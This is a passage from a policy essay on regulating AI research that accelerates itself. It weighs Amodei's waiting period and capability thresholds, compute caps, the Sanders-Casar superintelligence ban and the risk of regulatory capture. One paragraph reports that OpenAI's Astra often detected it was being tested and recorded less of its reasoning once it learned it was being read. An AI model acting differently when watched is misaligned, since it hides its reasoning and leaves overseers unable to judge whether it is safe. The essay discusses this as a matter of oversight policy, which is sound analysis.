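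The Stanford post recommends a similar approval step, along with sealed-off test environments and logs that nobody can alter. It argues that company directors may already have a duty to make sure such controls exist. In Delaware, where most leading AI companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to learn about serious risks. The post acknowledges that no court has applied this duty to recursive self-improvement and that shareholders would have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Directors therefore have a reason to ask for reports, but they probably face little legal risk if they then do little in response.

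People can't properly review every experiment, so requiring their approval would be more useful for a few large decisions, such as starting a major training run, removing a check on the agents, or adding a new model to the research.

That last decision would fit well at the end of a waiting period. Under Amodei's proposal, the model joins the research when the period ends, unless an agency extends it. If the law required a named person to sign a statement about what the evaluators had found, the model could not join until someone took responsibility for allowing it. The signature might become a formality, but a company makes this decision only a few times a year, so the person signing would at least have time to read the evidence.

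### Blocking training until safety catches up

Amodei's fifth principle is closer to an ordinary threshold control. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety and security. This would be a clear improvement on the companies' current frameworks, in which each company judges itself. But according to Diario TI, Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds. Diario TI also reports that OpenAI's rival plan, which relies on standards agreed among companies, gives the government no specific role.

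The agency would have to decide whether a model was safe enough, and current tests may not provide the answer. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

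The result of a case like Astra's would depend on who had the burden of proof. A finding of "we can't tell" would block the model if the company had to show that it was safe, but not if the agency had to show that it was dangerous. Amodei's phrase, blocking models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", could be read either way.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, expect this kind of regulation to fail because nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams (2026), they warn that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

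Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research instead. An inspector could check a cap from computing logs without judging whether any model was safe. However, better algorithms would let companies do more research under the same cap, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. They would also have to separate the computing used for research from the computing used to serve customers. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, perhaps partly because a cap would restrict safe and unsafe research alike.

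Neither method makes it easy to choose the right pace of progress. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI. According to thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak's plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the federal government has comprehensive rules. Sanders compares AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who need to brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

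The bill permanently bans crossing a threshold and also pauses "advanced AI development" without waiting for any threshold to be reached. The ban's threshold is hard to define because AI already surpasses people at many intellectual tasks and does worse at others. A court would need to know which abilities counted and who would test them. The pause is easier to enforce, since inspectors could look for large training runs without measuring how intelligent the resulting models were. But "advanced AI development" also needs a definition, and a pause that covered only training would leave companies free to improve their scaffolds.

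The pause would have much greater drawbacks than a waiting period. It would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and it might last for years if Congress couldn't agree on the rules meant to end it. Amodei rejects a pause because he worries about authoritarian states, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home can't be enough. If he is right about how long the work will take, Amodei's proposal is a useful first step towards much larger measures, but a waiting period might be enough if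 safety researchers need only a few more months. Nobody has good evidence for the shorter estimate, which is a strong reason to let the agency extend the wait.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, makes the narrower complaint that nothing Amodei proposes would prevent progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". His complaint is fair about the waiting period, which would slow an acceleration but not stop one. The fifth principle could stop one, but only if the agency set demanding thresholds and enforced them.

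### Who would control the regulator

Other critics think the proposal gives too much power to officials and to the companies that advise them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's "single point of failure". According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

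Amodei says that decisions to block a model should follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland accepts that disputed judgments are unavoidable but would rather the government made them than the companies. The law would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the argument about newcomers, at least until one of those companies approaches the frontier. Le Pogam's worry about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss, because agencies often depend on an industry for expertise, and very few people outside the leading AI companies understand how those companies train their models.

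A waiting period is less exposed to regulatory capture than a capability threshold. Anyone can check whether 60 days have passed, but an official judging whether safety has kept up with capability has plenty of room to favor a company. The waiting period's weak point is its exemptions, since a company could lobby for a broad definition of safety work while the 60 days stayed the same.

The companies might also produce impressive paperwork without becoming much safer. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough.

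Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law based on it. He says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now recommends nearly the opposite. Bullock understands that people at Anthropic call the draft a mistake, but he doesn't find that explanation plausible. He suggests that somebody write the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to take a public position on it.
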